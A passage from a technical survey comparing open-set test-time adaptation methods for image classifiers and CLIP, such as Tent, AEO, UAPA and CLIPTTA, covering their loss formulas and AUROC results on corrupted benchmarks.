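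AdaND also depends on how well frozen CLIP separates the images. Cao and colleagues expect it to do poorly where CLIP's own detection is poor. The satellite images of Wilds-FS-X, on which no method did much better than chance, would be such a case. Training the detector on its own decisions does not reliably solve this. It helped on most datasets, but on ImageNet the H-score fell from 73.09% to 41.34%, probably because errors built up as they do in Tent.

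Tent can still be useful with a good filter. When Cao and colleagues used it to update CLIP only on images that the detector accepted, accuracy on known classes in CIFAR-10 rose from 89.32% to 93.61%, while the rejection rate fell from 97.79% to 94.30%. The H-score rose by less than half a point.

### Lowering entropy for some images and raising it for others

Other methods adapt the classifier itself but treat likely unknown images differently. Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization*, studied models that combine several inputs, such as video and sound. Before any adaptation, detection was better when unknown samples had much higher average entropy than known ones, and Tent narrowed that gap. Their method, AEO, tries to widen it with the loss

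$$\mathcal{L}=-\tilde H\cdot\tanh\!\big(\beta(\tilde H-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\tilde H$ is the entropy divided by its maximum, $\alpha$ is a threshold and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. Training raises the entropy of samples above the threshold and lowers that of samples below it. Samples close to the threshold have almost no influence. (AEO has further loss terms that compare the predictions from the different inputs.)

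This works only if entropy puts most images on the correct side of the threshold. In the Office-Home example, the sketched mug has a scaled entropy of 0.83 and the keyboard photograph has 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, AEO would make the model less certain about the mug, a known class, and more certain that the keyboard is a computer. The entropies of known and unknown images often overlap, even when the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that the entropies of CIFAR-10-C images overlapped with those of house numbers and random noise.

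UniEnt also lowers entropy for likely known images and raises it for likely unknown ones, but it separates them by fitting two bell curves to a score of how poorly each image fits the known classes. UAPA, which Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, published in November 2026, combines two scores. Their reason is that a severe change of look can make known images uncertain while some unknown ones appear confident, so a single score is unreliable. The combined score is

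$$S=\lambda\,\big(1-\max_c\cos(f,w_c)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\tilde U,\qquad U=\frac{C}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(\text{softplus}(h_c)+1\big)}.$$

In the term weighted by $\lambda$, $f$ is the image vector from an unadapted copy of the model and $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $c$. This term is high when the image resembles no known class. In the other term, $h_c$ is the adapted model's raw output for class $c$, $C$ is the number of classes, and softplus is a smooth function that makes every output positive. $U$ is therefore high when all the outputs are low, and $\tilde U$ is $U$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the batch. Images with $S$ above a threshold count as unknown.

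Both parts depend on how high the outputs are, so the invented wolf would get a higher $S$ than the dog, although the softmax gives both the same probabilities. However, because of the rescaling, the least certain image in a batch of only known images still gets a $\tilde U$ of almost 1 and may be classified as unknown.

Besides adjusting the entropies, UAPA pulls likely known images towards an average vector for their predicted class and pushes likely unknown ones away from all such averages. The tests applied the same damage, at the highest strength, to known and unknown images. These are the AUROCs:

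| Method | CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet | CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet | Tiny-ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet-C, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.89% | 60.55% | 48.11% | 48.45% |
| Tent | 67.79% | 59.42% | 52.22% | 52.70% |
| UniEnt | 92.15% | 88.07% | 61.77% | 46.86% |
| UAPA | 96.18% | 93.26% | 67.47% | 52.87% |

The unknown images were house numbers for the two CIFAR sets and photographs of unlisted classes for Tiny-ImageNet-C, which has small pictures of ImageNet classes. UAPA did best in every test, but on the vision transformer (ViT-Base) it was close to chance. None of these networks is CLIP, and all of them learned a fixed set of classes from labelled images. The results therefore do not show that the combined score would work with class names, especially on long lists, where CLIP's raw cosine does worse than the softmax.

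### A loss that depends on the whole batch

CLIPTTA, the method of Lafon and colleagues, adapts CLIP with a loss closer to the one that trained it. Each of the $N$ images in a batch gets a caption with its predicted class, such as "a photo of a horse". The probability that image $i$ matches the caption of image $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(z_i,t_l)/\tau)},$$

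where $z_i$ is the image vector and $t_j$ the caption's text vector. CLIPTTA lowers the entropy of these probabilities, which run over the captions in the batch instead of the class list.

If the model labels every image in a batch of four "horse", all four captions are identical, and each $p_{ij}$ is 25% whatever the images look like. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so adaptation stops, whereas Tent would keep moving the images towards "horse". In more varied batches, confident predictions for other images can also move a mislabelled image away from its predicted class. Tent's loss cannot do this because it treats each image separately. CLIPTTA also includes a memory of confident images and a term that spreads the predictions over the classes.

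For streams with unknown classes, Lafon and colleagues add an outlier contrastive exposure (OCE) loss. It gives each image a weight $w_i=\text{sigmoid}(m_i-\alpha)$, where $m_i$ is the image's largest softmax probability and $\alpha$ is a learned threshold. The loss widens the gap between two average scores, one weighted by $w_i$ to favour likely known images and the other by $1-w_i$ to favour likely unknown ones. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the weights in the printed formula stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so every image counts substantially in both averages. Training roughly raises the scores that are already high and lowers the rest, including those of known images that are hard to classify.

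They tested this on batches of 128 known and 128 unknown images, with ImageNet as the known set and scenes from Places as the unknown one. In a further test, they applied the same kinds of damage to both sets at the highest strength. Each cell gives the accuracy on known images without any rejection, the AUROC, and the share of unknown images that pass when the threshold keeps 95% of known ones, in percent:

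| Method | Clean images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 66.7 / 90.1 / 43.8 | 24.6 / 68.6 / 89.2 |
| Tent | 12.4 / 49.9 / 89.4 | 2.1 / 48.0 / 95.0 |
| UniEnt | 65.2 / 95.4 / 17.1 | 23.6 / 44.8 / 90.8 |
| CLIPTTA | 67.6 / 93.5 / 25.7 | – |
| CLIPTTA with OCE | 67.6 / 97.7 / 9.7 | 39.0 / 89.0 / 43.2 |

Tent's collapse is far worse here than in Cao and colleagues' tests, where it still labelled 53.7% of the known ImageNet images correctly after rejection. Much of the difference is probably due to the set-up here, in which Tent took ten update steps per batch and had no filter for unknown images. In the same set-up on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unknown images, Tent raised accuracy from 89.3% to 93.0% but cut the AUROC from 98.5% to 42.3%, so house numbers tended to look more "known" than the known images.

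The 9.7% for CLIPTTA with OCE looks too good for this pair of collections. As noted earlier, many Places images show an ImageNet class, and a system that recognised classes correctly should accept them. CLIPTTA may instead be learning to tell scene photographs from ImageNet photographs. The results on damaged images better show how the methods handle a change in appearance, because the known and unknown images are both damaged. UniEnt, which did well on clean images, fell below chance on damaged ones. CLIPTTA with OCE kept an AUROC of 89.0%, but it still accepted 43.2% of the unknown images at the 95% threshold.

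Lafon and colleagues do not report how many images the learned threshold $\alpha$ rejects, so their results do not include an H-score. In their tests on clean ImageNet, raising the weight of the OCE loss from 1 to 100 increased the AUROC from 97.7% to 99.2% but lowered accuracy on the known images from 67.6% to 56.6%.
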